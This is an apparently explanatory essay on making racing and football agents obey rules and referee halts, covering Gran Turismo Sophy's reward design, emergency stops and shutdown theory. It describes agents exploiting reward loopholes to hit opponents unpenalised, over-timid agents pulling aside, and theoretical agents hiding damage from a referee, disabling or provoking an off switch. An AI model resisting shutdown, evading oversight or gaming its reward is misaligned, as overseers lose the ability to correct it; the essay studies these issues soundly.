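Gran Turismo Sophy is probably the best-documented attempt to teach sporting conduct through a reward. Sony AI trained it by reinforcement learning to race against people in the PlayStation game Gran Turismo Sport. The agent earned reward for progress along the track and for gaining ground on nearby cars, and lost reward for leaving the track, hitting walls and colliding with other cars (Wurman, Barrett and colleagues, 2022, *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning*).

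Human stewards decide which collisions deserve a penalty. The game then slows the penalised car to 100 kilometres per hour in certain zones of the track, so no driver, human or program, can refuse the penalty. Sophy had to learn to avoid penalties but not to obey them, which makes its record only indirect evidence of how well a reward can teach an agent to stop on command.

The stewards' judgement was hard to turn into a reward. The game reported when cars touched but not who was to blame, and stewards also considered the context, such as how the contact affected each car. Delay would have been another obstacle. Sophy chose an action ten times per second with a discount rate of 0.9896, so a loss 30 seconds in the future counted for

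0.9896³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.04

or 4 percent of an immediate loss. Having to slow down later in the lap would barely have affected what the agent learned, which is a good reason to penalise the collision itself, as the researchers did.

Sony AI first penalized its racing agent for every collision, whoever caused it. According to *Don’t Cross That Line! How Our AI Agent Learned Sportsmanship* (2022), the agent then sometimes braked near opponents or gave way to them. To demonstrate the effect, the team trained another agent with very large penalties. It pulled over to the side of the road, waited for the other cars to pass, and then drove on alone.

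The researchers next tried to penalise only the collisions that Sophy caused. They had too few labelled examples to train a program to assign blame, so they wrote rules by hand. With every version, the agent found ways to hit opponents without triggering a penalty. In an internal test just over a week before Sophy's first public event, the agents were pushing opponents out of the way, and the feedback was that officials would throw the agents out of a real race.

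The final reward added up three penalties:

a × (any contact) + b × (hitting a car ahead) × (difference in velocity)² + c × (unsporting contact)

The researchers tuned the weights a, b and c by hand. They used the last term only on the fastest track, the Circuit de la Sarthe, for collisions that were probably Sophy's fault, such as sideswiping a car on a straight. The small penalty for any contact closed the loopholes. The other two penalties were larger and applied to clearer offences, so the agent had less reason to keep away from every car.

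When Wurman and colleagues retrained the agent without parts of this penalty, it became much more aggressive, and test drivers and stewards judged it far too unsportsmanlike. On Sarthe, simply raising the penalty for any contact made the agent very timid.

The training opponents also mattered. Agents that practised only against the game's built-in drivers caused many collisions. Agents that practised against reckless opponents learned that being near another car usually led to a crash, so they kept their distance and raced poorly. A rival could exploit such an agent by driving at it until it gave way.

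### The two races of 2021

Four copies of Sophy raced against four of the world's best Gran Turismo players on three tracks. The human team won 86–70 on 2 July 2021, and Sophy won the rematch 104–52 on 21 October.

On the last lap in July, one of the Sophy cars braked and let a human driver, Tomoaki Yamanaka, pass it. Sony AI's *The Race to Turn a World-class AI into a World Champion* (2022) attributes this to Sophy's training: its opponents could not catch up once they were behind, so it had little experience of being overtaken. Before the rematch, the team trained it against better opponents and added a test for unnecessary braking. Although the braking looks like the result of too strong a collision penalty, lowering the penalty might have produced more crashes without fixing the problem.

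Sophy still broke the rules occasionally. In July, its four cars received two penalties for collisions and one warning, while the human drivers received one penalty. On Sarthe in October, Sophy received two penalties for excessive contact, and the humans received one penalty and two warnings. These numbers are too small to show which team drove more cleanly.

Agents trained with the same reward can also behave differently from one day of training to the next. Even after the agent had stopped improving overall, successive versions differed slightly in their skills. A committee therefore chose among saved versions, using collision counts, practice races and the opinions of test drivers. A team that relies on the reward for obedience needs to run similar checks on the exact version it plans to enter.

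Sony AI later said it was refining Sophy's etiquette for a broader range of players. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) reports that version 2.1 competes against people in some custom races in Gran Turismo 7, where the game still supplies the race rules. *A Champion-level Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Competitive Racing in Gran Turismo* (2025) notes that Sophy relied on exact information about opponents' positions, which is hard to get outside a simulator. A real racing car that had learned the same etiquette could still hit an opponent it failed to detect.

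*Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) describes a system that uses large general-purpose AI models to write a reward function from a text description. One description asked for an agent that races in reverse, and another for an agent that drifts as much as possible, each "while otherwise obeying standard motorsport rules". Human evaluators found that the agents behaved as desired, but we can't infer from this how often a steward would have penalised them. The system saves engineers work, but speed and good conduct still have to be balanced in the reward it writes.

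### A price or a limit

A penalty in the reward puts a price on breaking a rule. Let J(π) be the return that a policy π can expect from playing, and C(π) the number of violations it can expect to commit. With a penalised reward, the agent maximises

J(π) − λC(π)

where λ is the price of one violation. This is the deterrence condition again, except that the designers set the penalty and it applies during training. A constrained objective sets a limit, d, on the number of violations instead:

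maximise J(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d

Suppose a robot footballer could learn any of the three policies below. The last three columns show each policy's score under a penalised reward, with a goal worth 1.

| Policy | Goals per match | Violations per match | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 | λ = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Prompt | 2.0 | 0.1 | 1.95 | 1.9 | 0.5 |
| Reckless | 2.6 | 1.0 | 2.1 | 1.6 | −12.4 |

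Any reward penalty between about 0.67 and 10 selects the prompt policy. A penalty of 0.5 is too low and selects the reckless policy, while 15 is too high and selects the cautious one.

That range depends on the value of a goal. If the designers triple that value for a final, the penalty for a violation has to be between 2 and 30, and a penalty of 1 now selects the reckless policy. A limit of 0.1 violations per match selects the prompt policy in both cases.

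The two approaches are closely related, because a common way to train an agent under a constraint is to raise the penalty λ while the agent commits too many violations and lower it when the agent is within the limit. The designers choose the limit, and training sets the penalty. *Learning Agile Striker Skills for Humanoid Soccer Robots from Noisy Sensory Input* (2025) used constrained reinforcement learning to refine a humanoid's kicking motion. The robot, a Booster T1, succeeded in 66.7 percent of its attempts across five arrangements of the ball and goal. The constraints were meant to improve the motion, so the result does not show that the method would make a robot obey a referee.

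A limit on the average number of violations still lets the agent choose when to commit them. If it may break a rule once in ten matches, its best strategy is to save that violation for when it gains the most. Setting the limit to zero prevents this, but in the example only the cautious policy meets that limit, because even the prompt policy occasionally breaks the rule by accident.

For a halt, designers can forbid specific actions instead. The planner then chooses

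the action with the highest value among those in A(s)

where A(s) is the set of actions permitted in state s. During a halt, this set contains only "brake". The agent may value a shot at 1 or at 1,000, but it brakes either way. A hard constraint of this kind works because a robot can always try to brake. Collisions are different, because they also depend on what the opponent does. A driver may brake a fraction of a second earlier than Sophy expects, and no simple list of forbidden steering movements could rule out every crash. For rules like this, a penalty in the reward is more useful.

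### Programmed states above learned skills

B-Human's 2026 robots combine learned movements with programmed decisions. Röfer, Laue and colleagues (2026), in *Team Description for RoboCup 2026*, report that the robots walk at up to 1.5 metres per second and kick the ball at up to 10. In training, the kicking policy had to approach the ball from any distance and kick it in a given direction and at a given speed. This kind of training aims at accurate kicks rather than winning matches, so it gives the policy no reason to shoot after a halt.

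A program controls when the robot uses each skill. *CABSL 2* (Röfer, 2026) presents a language for programming robot behaviour as a hierarchy of finite state machines, and its design draws on B-Human's software. A finite state machine is always in one state from a fixed list, and rules determine when it moves to another. The humanoid league's game states fit this structure well. While the robot is in the "playing" state, for example, a lower-level machine can select between searching for the ball, walking to it and kicking it. When the referee penalises the robot, the higher-level machine leaves "playing" and none of those options is available.

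The main advantage of this design is that the robot doesn't have to learn what a halt means. If the league changes a rule, the team can edit the program without retraining the walk. Programmers can also test every change of state before the match, but they couldn't test every situation a neural network might face.

The documentation of HULKs, another German team, describes such a program in detail. Every 20 milliseconds, the software goes through a list of conditions from top to bottom and acts on the first that applies:

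1. The robot is in a mode that makes its joints yield, is preparing to move, or has received an order to stop.
2. A developer has switched on remote control or is sending the robot test commands.
3. The half is over or the robot is serving a penalty, so it stands still.
4. The robot is waiting for the match to begin.
5. It has fallen and can get up.
6. It is waiting for or walking to a kick-off.
7. It is playing.

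If nothing on the list applies, the robot stands. An order to stop takes priority over everything to do with playing, and a robot walking at 1.5 metres per second travels only 3 centimetres between checks. But remote control comes before penalties on the list, so a setting left on after a test could let somebody move a penalised robot.

The total stopping time also includes the network delay and the time the legs take to come to rest. A robot cannot freeze in mid-stride, and switching from one learned skill to another at the wrong moment can make it lose control. Sophy lost control this way in July 2021, when each car had one policy for driving alone and another for driving in traffic. One car switched policies mid-turn. According to Sony AI, the traffic policy could not handle the car's speed and position, and the car spun off the track. For the rematch, the team trained a single policy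 for both situations.

B-Human's *Working with a Robot* contains rules to prevent similar accidents. Every movement must have a defined range of conditions in which it may run, and must stop if the robot leaves that range. Learned movements must also check their input data. Programmers therefore have to plan how the robot gets from each skill to a safe standing position, because a robot balancing on one leg needs more than an instruction to stop kicking.

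### When a rule becomes a cost

Planners can also include penalties, such as the time penalty that B-Human uses to keep a robot from touching the ball twice after taking a free kick.

Suppose the kicker could reach the ball in one second and a teammate in six. A 20-second penalty raises the kicker's score to 21, so the teammate goes. The penalty avoids the need for a separate free-kick procedure. It also lets the kicker keep moving and help in other ways, whereas a full stop would leave the team a player short.

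However, the cost lasts only a few seconds, while the ban lasts until another robot touches the ball. If the teammate falls over on the way, the cost may run out and the kicker may go for the ball illegally. If no teammate is left on the field, the kicker is the only candidate and gets the job however high its cost is. To cover these cases, the program would need another rule that lets it choose nobody.

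Programmed rules often fail in situations their programmers did not anticipate. UT Austin (2026) reports that its robots repeatedly tried to pass from a free kick when they had no teammates on the field. The team concluded that it should have tested its game logic more thoroughly in simulation. Once someone has seen an error like this, it is fairly easy to trace and correct. But when a learned policy collides with opponents too often, engineers may have to change the reward, the training opponents or both, then retrain the policy for days.

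A planner that forbids shooting during a halt also can't stop the robot from avoiding halts beforehand. A learner that chooses the tactics may steer away from places where halts are common, unless the designers use a learning rule that makes it indifferent to halts. The problem is smaller in B-Human's system because programmers write the tactics, but it would grow if the team used reinforcement learning to decide where its robots go and when they shoot.

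### Stops from outside the agent

Obedience built into the reward or the planner fails if the program that controls the robot crashes. García, Barber and Salichs (2014), in *Design and Development of a Wireless Emergency Start and Stop System*, argue that an emergency stop must therefore work in parallel with the robot's main control and independently of it.

B-Human built a wireless emergency switch into its router for use in practice. The robots also have an emergency mode, in which they ignore all commands from the regular B-Human software. On the smaller Booster K1, pressing a button on the robot puts the joints into damping mode, where they resist movement but no longer follow commands to walk or kick. On the larger T1, an emergency button cuts power to the motors.

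The K1 robot is easier to stop than to start. A short press of its emergency button stops it, but leaving emergency mode takes a long press, and the robot ignores every other button until then. An accidental touch can therefore interrupt play but should not set a stopped robot walking.

B-Human's switch belongs to the team, but a referee needs a stop that works the same way on every robot. RoboCupJunior (2025) moves toward this with a communications module, which each team connects to its robot through a single pin that carries the referee's start and stop signals. Under RoboCupJunior's (2024) draft rules, team captains still started their robots by hand on the referee's command, so a captain with quick reactions could gain a small advantage.

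The module enforces a stop if its wire controls a switch between the battery and the motors, because the robot then stops whatever its program does. If the wire leads to the robot's main program instead, stopping depends on that program reading the signal and turning off the motors. A crashed program would miss the signal, and a dishonest team could write one that reacts late. Organisers who want an enforced stop need to specify the switch and test it during inspection.

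If a voltage on the pin means "play" and no voltage means "stop", a loose wire that breaks the connection will stop the robot. With the opposite arrangement, it would leave the robot running, and the referee couldn't signal it to stop.

An external stop leaves the agent the least room to trade obedience for scoring, because it disconnects the motors no matter how large the reward for scoring is. The agent must not be able to interfere with the stop, a condition the robot dog's off switch did not meet.

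### When cutting power is dangerous

A wheeled robot without power usually rolls to a halt, but a humanoid needs its motors to stay upright. Suppose that a humanoid 1.9 metres tall, like the largest at the Beijing games, lost power and toppled like a rigid pole. Its head would hit the ground at

√(3 × 9.8 × 1.9) ≈ 7.5 metres per second

or 27 kilometres per hour. A real robot's legs would fold, so it would fall differently, but an 80-kilogram machine could still injure anyone beside it.

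B-Human warns that its robots fall when the motors lose power or go into damping mode, and tells people to take hold of the handle first unless it is an emergency. The *Emergency Halt Procedure* in the documentation for Kangaroo, another legged robot, tells operators to secure the robot with a crane or other support before using the emergency stop. Operators can do this in a laboratory but not on a football pitch.

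Damping is a compromise between keeping the robot under control and cutting its power. Rainbow Robotics' *Emergency Stop & Recovery* describes a robot whose joints switch to high damping when somebody presses the emergency stop button. The robot no longer accepts commands and may sink to the ground under its own weight, but the resistance in its joints should slow its fall.

According to B-Human's *Handling the Robots*, a person can interrupt a robot at any moment while it is getting up, but the robot will then damage itself. A referee who used the emergency stop for every routine halt would soon leave both teams with broken robots. For routine halts, the robot's own software should bring it to a stable stand, and officials should keep the emergency stop for danger.

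Humanoid leagues have faced this choice. The 2019 rules required an emergency button that made a robot stop moving at once or, ideally, go limp or lose power. Reinaldo Bianchi of team RoboFEI asked on the league's forum whether a robot could freeze with its motors still on. A frozen robot is less likely to fall, but anyone who reaches into its joints has to trust the software to keep it still.

The same problem arises when officials remove a penalised robot. B-Human warns that a robot in its normal walking mode is not safe to carry, even if it is standing still and its light shows that it is serving a penalty. The learned policies are still running and may start harmful movements if the feet leave the ground. Although the robot's software has obeyed the referee, an official still needs to switch it to a safer mode before picking it up.

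Restarting can also be dangerous. A robot at the University of Hertfordshire's Robot House stops if its wireless emergency button loses contact. Robot House's *Initialisation and recovery* warns that the robot may still have its old destination stored and set off for it as soon as somebody releases the stop. Similarly, a robot footballer could finish an interrupted kick while an official is still standing over the ball. Releasing an emergency stop should therefore return the robot to a waiting state, and only the referee's next signal should let it play.

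### Using all three

Each design does best on a different test:

| Test | Reward | Planner | Outside the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| What can the agent trade away? | Any rule, if the gain exceeds the price | Not a forbidden action, but it may avoid situations where the ban applies | Nothing once stopped, but it may avoid or disable the stop if it can |
| How fast does it stop? | As fast as training has taught it to, with no guarantee | By the next check, plus the time the body needs to stop safely | Commands end almost at once, but the robot may fall |
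| What if the signal gets lost? | The agent plays on unless it has learned to stop | It plays on unless the program treats silence as a halt | It stops if the connection is built to fail safely |
| What if the agent's software crashes? | No protection | No protection if the planner crashes too | It still works if it is truly separate |

A penalty in the reward works best for conduct that nobody can define precisely, such as how close to drive to a rival. Clear orders like "halt" belong in the planner, because the correct response is known and the reward for winning should not affect it. The robot also needs a stop mechanism outside the agent for when people are in danger or its software crashes.

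These designs can work together if the gentler ones act first. When the referee calls a halt, the planner should bring the robot to a stable stand. If the robot is still moving when the two-second grace period ends, an organiser's device can put its joints into damping mode, with cutting the power as the last step. At 1.5 metres per second, a humanoid that ignores the halt could walk three metres during the grace period, so a referee who sees somebody closer than that should use the emergency stop immediately.

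DARPA's *Transponder and Emergency Stop Integration Guide* describes the three-level emergency stop required in its Subterranean Challenge, a competition for robots exploring underground. For the second level, DARPA supplied a wireless receiver that teams had to fit to every mobile robot weighing more than half a kilogram. Giving every team the same receiver makes inspection easier and prevents a team from gaining an advantage with a slower stop.

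More layers help only if they do not fail together. Suppose that the planner misses one halt in 100 and the external stop fails once in 1,000 attempts. If the failures are independent, both will fail once in

100 × 1,000 = 100,000 halts

But if both depend on the same radio, and it fails once in 1,000 halts, the combined system will fail at least that often. Separate batteries, radios and processors cost money and add weight, and a team trying to win would rather use that money and weight for stronger motors, so organisers have a good reason to make separate parts compulsory.

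The external device can also fail if someone sets it up incorrectly. Husarion's *EMU Configuration* describes a unit that can stop a robot's movement or turn off its power, depending on how the user sets a group of switches. The manufacturer tells users to always test their settings.

Layers can also hide a fault. If the external device stops a robot whenever its planner fails to, the robot will always appear to obey, and its team may not notice the problem. The device should therefore record each time it does this. Officials could then treat a robot that repeatedly needs an enforced stop as faulty, even if it has never touched anyone.

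## Should an agent obey a call it believes is wrong?

In organised sport, the standard answer is to comply first and contest the call afterwards. Under IFAB's *Laws of the Game* (2026), footballers must respect the referee's decisions, right or wrong, and a player who shows dissent gets a yellow card. The Small Size League similarly treats the referee's decisions on facts as final and disobeying the referee as unsporting behaviour, but a team can object with a challenge flag.

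### Complying first

Each team starts a match with three challenge flags, an idea that RoboCup took from American football. A team can use a flag to contest one ruling, but only while it has a timeout left. Every challenge uses up a flag. The referee corrects the ruling if it was wrong; otherwise, the team also loses a timeout.

Let p be the probability that the call was wrong, V the value of having it corrected and T the value of a timeout. A challenge pays when

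p > T / (V + T)

Suppose a failed challenge loses a timeout worth 0.05 goals. If overturning a yellow card is worth 0.3 goals, a team should challenge the card when there is more than a one in seven chance that it was wrong. For a free kick worth 0.05 goals, the chance has to be more than one in two. The challenge flag may also be useful later, so teams should be a little more selective early in a match.

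Complying first keeps people safe and the match moving even when the robot is mistaken. But a successful challenge can only correct the record, for example by cancelling a card or awarding a goal. It can't recreate a position, so if the referee halts play because of a spectator who turns out to be behind the barrier, the blue robot does not get its open goal back. The challenge might also fail, because the referee is allowed to halt play at will and so has arguably made no error.

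Human football also leaves some known errors in place. Once play has restarted, the referee cannot change the restart decision, even after realising it was wrong. IFAB limits video review to clear errors and serious missed incidents, mainly those involving goals, penalty kicks, red cards and mistaken identity.

### When deferring pays

The sporting rule binds a robot whatever it believes. Some AI researchers have instead looked for conditions under which an agent would defer because it expects deferring to produce a better result. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that tries to do what is best for a human but is unsure what that is. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the act and wait for the human to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

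Suppose that the act is worth +2 with probability 0.6 and −2 with probability 0.4, and that being switched off is worth 0. Acting at once yields

0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 2 = 0.4

An overseer who never errs allows the act only when it is good, so deferring yields 0.6 × 2, or 1.2. Now let the overseer make the wrong choice at a rate e, whether the act is good or bad. Deferring then yields

0.6 × 2 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 2 × e = 1.2 − 2e

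This is more than 0.4 only while e is below 0.4. The robot has a 40 percent chance of being wrong if it acts alone, so it gains from deferring only to somebody who errs less often than that. A more confident robot needs a better overseer:

| Robot's confidence that the act is good | Gain from deferring to a perfect overseer | Highest error rate at which deferring still pays |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.8 | 40% |
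| 90% | 0.2 | 10% |
| 99% | 0.02 | 1% |

The kind of error also matters. If the overseer never allows a bad act but sometimes blocks a good one, deferring yields 1.2 × (1 − e), and the robot should defer even if it loses up to two-thirds of its good acts. *The Off-Switch Game* instead models a human who errs less often when more is at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the model to any pattern of human error and any robot beliefs, and proves that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

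Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to an overseer who never errs is at least as good as any alternative. Deferring is strictly better if the robot thinks the act could turn out well or badly. But they do not recommend deference in every case. For example, they say a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool should not give the toddler an off switch.

Designers could make a robot defer more by making it less certain about what people want, but then it would choose worse actions. In simulations, this loss grew with the number of actions the robot could choose from. A team that wants to win therefore has a reason to make its robot more certain, which also makes it harder to correct.

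Another limitation of the model is that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about what the human wants. If there were other sources, the robot might do better to disable the switch, find out more and then decide for itself. A robot footballer has plenty of other information, because it can follow the ball and the other robots.

### Obeying people who make mistakes

The robot in the off-switch game makes a single decision. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) instead studied a robot that receives a series of orders and gradually infers from them what its owner wants. They prove that if the human ever errs, the best possible robot sometimes disobeys. In their simulations, the robot became less obedient as it learned, until it followed only the correct orders.

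This result assumes that the robot's model includes everything the human cares about. When the researchers left some of those things out, the robot disobeyed too often and could do worse than one that simply followed orders. Adding irrelevant considerations was much less harmful. The robot was more obedient at first and still learned to do better than one that always obeyed.

A robot of this kind never follows an order that no preferences in its model could explain. Suppose a robot footballer's model covers only goals, possession and field position. No weighting of the three could justify stopping in front of an open goal, so the robot would treat every order to stop there as a mistake. If the model also included the safety of people near the pitch, that could explain the order, even when the robot could not see anybody.

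Milli and colleagues suggest a way to detect the problem. The robot obeys its first few orders and checks how often it would have disobeyed them based on its own estimate of what the human wants. If it would often have disobeyed, its model is probably missing something and it should go on obeying. In their simulations, a trial period of ten orders reduced the damage from a missing consideration and did not worsen long-run results when the model was complete. A football team could run the same check in practice matches. For now, the researchers recommend erring on the side of obedience.

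### When the guarantee fails

The case for deferring resembles a theorem in decision theory, which holds that free information never makes a decision-maker worse off in expectation. In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) argues that AI agents may not meet the theorem's conditions. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst outcome may refuse information because it could be misleading. The theorem also requires an agent to be certain that it will update its beliefs exactly as probability theory prescribes. In general, no computer can perform such updates efficiently, and an agent that knows it might get an update wrong can sometimes do better by not asking for the information.

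Even an agent that values information may mishear the answer. In Neth's example, an assistant called Rob is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking is worth between −10 and 90 to her, with every value equally likely, so booking without asking is worth 40 on average. If Rob asks, Alice says yes nine times out of ten, and those bookings are worth 45 on average, so asking is worth 0.9 × 45, or 40.5.

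The advantage of asking is only 0.5, so a little noise can cancel it. Suppose that Rob mishears yes as no, or no as yes, with probability g. Asking is then worth

40.5 − 41g

If g is above about 1.2 percent, Rob does better not to ask. Whistle detectors in robot football make mistakes far more often than that during play, so a confident robot that reasoned like Rob would see little value in a referee it could not hear clearly.

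### Whose interests does the referee protect?

The off-switch game assumes that the overseer judges an act by the same standard as the robot. *Human Control* similarly focuses on one party, counting a shutdown problem as solved if the expected result for the human is not negative. A referee also has to protect the opponent and anyone near the pitch, and has no reason to care whether blue's shot goes in. A halt is therefore weak evidence about whether shooting would have been good for blue.

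If the referee halts 30 percent of blue's attacks for reasons unrelated to their chance of success, then with the numbers above, deferring yields 0.7 × 0.4, or 0.28, which is less than the 0.4 from playing on. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues likewise point out that deferring to a switch that goes off at random is never better than the best alternative. A more accurate referee would not change this, because the referee is not trying to work out what is good for blue.

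The builders could make the robot care about bystanders. Say that injuring somebody counts as −1,000, and that one halt in 50 is called because of a person the robot would otherwise hit. Playing on after a halt is then worth

0.4 − 1,000 / 50 = −19.6

The robot should brake. But if the pitch looks empty, it may conclude that the referee only wants to recalibrate the cameras, and estimate a one in 5,000 chance of hitting somebody. Playing on is then worth 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2, so the robot shoots. Whether it obeys depends on its guess about why the referee called the halt, and that guess is least reliable when there is somebody it has failed to see.

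### Thornley's theorem

An agent that would rather play on also has a reason to interfere before the referee gives any signal. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) models this as a game between an agent and a human in which the agent can block or cause its own shutdown. One of the paper's requirements is that blocking is never the agent's best choice when the human wants it to shut down.

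Thornley proves how hard it is to meet demands like this one. In his model, the agent can leave the shutdown button alone, try to prevent somebody from pressing it, or try to cause a press. These actions change only the probability of a press. The theorem covers any agent that meets six conditions:

- Its preference between two prospects does not depend on what else is on offer.
- It thinks at least one step ahead and judges its actions by what it expects to follow.
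- It does not care whether it has tried to interfere with the button, only about what happens as a result.
- It does not mind if probability shifts between prospects that it ranks equally.
- If it ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, it ranks A at least as high as C.
- It prefers A to B exactly when it also prefers a higher chance of getting A instead of B.

Such an agent will reliably try to prevent a button press if it prefers what happens without one, and it will try to cause a press if it prefers what happens after it.

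Suppose that blue's attack is worth 1 if play continues and 0.2 if the referee calls a halt. The chance of a halt is 30 percent if blue plays normally, 10 percent if it hides a loose cover from the referee, and 80 percent if it provokes a stoppage:

| Blue's choice | Expected value when attacking | Expected value if the halt is worth 1 and playing on 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Play normally | 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 1 = 0.76 | 0.44 |
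| Hide the damage | 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.92 | 0.28 |
| Provoke a halt | 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.36 | 0.84 |

The last column could describe blue when it is defending and about to concede. The theorem depends only on the order of preference, not on these numbers. The reasoning should also apply to a temporary halt, because blue still compares the same two prospects.

An agent that never cared about the button would escape the theorem, but Thornley's second theorem implies that useful agents will usually care. He imagines an agent that discovers between zero and five facts in either a short or a long life, and prefers more facts to fewer when the length is the same. If it can rank every pair of prospects, it can be indifferent in at most 6 of the 36 comparisons between a short life and a long one. A third theorem shows that even slightly patient agents will sometimes accept a loss now to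 influence the button later, and that more patient agents will accept larger losses. For example, a patient robot might take a slower route to the ball to keep its damaged side out of sight.

Engineers could train the agent to dislike interfering with the button, which would break the third condition. Thornley doubts that this would give real assurance, because engineers cannot predict AI systems well enough to know that the dislike is strong enough and covers every form of interference. He prefers to explore agents that cannot rank every pair of prospects. Such an agent might have no preference between a short life and a long one, even if one of them became slightly better.

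### Thorstad's reply

Thorstad objects that the theorem describes what an agent prefers before anyone has asked it to stop. In his version of the model, a person may first make a request, and the request can change what the agent prefers, as with the dog that drops its find when told to. An agent that cares about respecting the request is also no longer indifferent to interfering with the button, so it does not meet the theorem's third condition.

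This is a good answer to the worry that an agent will ignore a halt, but it is less convincing for interference that comes before the halt. A robot that brakes on every signal may still hide its loose cover so that the referee doesn't call a stop. Respect for people's wishes could prevent this too, but only if the robot also respected wishes that the referee has not yet expressed.

Thorstad, who is mainly concerned with existential catastrophe, argues that an agent can fall well short of doing everything people want and still not cause a catastrophe after an emphatic warning. A referee needs more, because a robot that would never endanger humanity may still take a shot half a second after the whistle.

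His second argument is that the remedies make agents perform worse. He discusses a 2026 study in which Carissa Cullen, Thornley and colleagues trained agents to have preferences only between histories of the same length. The agents moved around small grids collecting coins, and could press a button to make the game last longer. The researchers rewarded them for choosing at random between a short and a long game, and for collecting as many coins as possible in the one they chose. The agents learned to do both almost perfectly.

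Now suppose the short game offers one coin and the long game ten. An ordinary agent always extends the game and collects ten. An agent that picks each length half the time collects 5.5 on average, yet it gets the maximum usefulness score because the measure compares it only with the best result for the length it chose. Thorstad points out that adding coins to the long game can make the loss as large as one likes, though in this example it stays below half of the total. He acknowledges that Cullen and colleagues know their measure differs from everyday usefulness.

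Thornley does not appear to have answered Thorstad directly, but in an earlier online comment he explained why he expects advanced agents of this kind not to seek their own shutdown. In practice, they would choose between gambles over histories of different lengths, and he argues that they would not spend resources to make one length more likely than another. This supports the claim that they would be safe, but the drawback remains that an agent that will not spend resources to stay in operation will also pass up easy, harmless ways to go on being useful.

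The remedy is also a poor fit for a match. A halt pauses the clock, so if the designers measure a history's length by playing time, the halt doesn't change it, and the agent may still prefer having the halt or not having it. Being sent off does shorten a robot's match, but a robot that made no effort to avoid being sent off would not be deterred by red cards, and deterrence is much of the reason for having them.

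### Halts without exceptions, penalties with appeals

Since none of these methods reliably gives a competitor an incentive to defer to a referee, there is a good case for a fixed rule that a robot must obey any halt signal it has verified as genuine, even if it believes the call is wrong. Its team can contest penalties afterwards.

As with a signal that may be false, the two possible mistakes have very unequal costs. In the example above, obeying a mistaken halt costs blue 0.8 goals. Suppose that an injury is as bad as losing 1,000 goals. Ignoring the halt would then make sense only if the chance that it was preventing an injury were below

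0.8 / 1,000.8 ≈ 0.08 percent

A robot that sees only part of the pitch could seldom be sure that a call is wrong, and a goal scored after the halt should not count anyway.

An exception for mistaken halts would also reward teams whose software is quick to classify a halt as mistaken, and the referee could not tell a genuine error from one made to gain an advantage. A rule with no exceptions is much easier to check, since the referee only has to see whether the robot was still moving after two seconds.

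Teams can be allowed to challenge penalties because a delay in settling them seldom endangers anyone, and the referee can often reverse them. A team should still comply while its challenge is being decided. If it takes a robot off after a wrong yellow card and wins its challenge 30 seconds later, it has played a robot short for a quarter of the penalty, but it can bring the robot back for the rest.

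The best objection to unconditional obedience is that stopping can be dangerous. A racing car that brakes hard in a fast corner may be hit from behind, as happened to a stationary car in Abu Dhabi in 2025. A humanoid that freezes mid-stride may fall on the person the halt was meant to protect. In such cases, the robot may have information that the referee lacks, and requiring it to stop anyway could cause the injury the rule is supposed to prevent.

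Organisers can answer much of this objection by defining a halt as an order to reach a safe stop within the grace period. The robot then decides how to stop, for example by finishing its step or pulling off the racing line, but not whether to. A team could still abuse this rule by claiming that the safest way to stop takes its robot past the ball, but a short grace period and a ban on touching the ball limit what it could gain. The objection has little force for small wheeled robots, which can stand still almost anywhere without harm. It is much more serious for racing cars, because a safe stopping place may be several corners away and a two-second limit would be dangerous.
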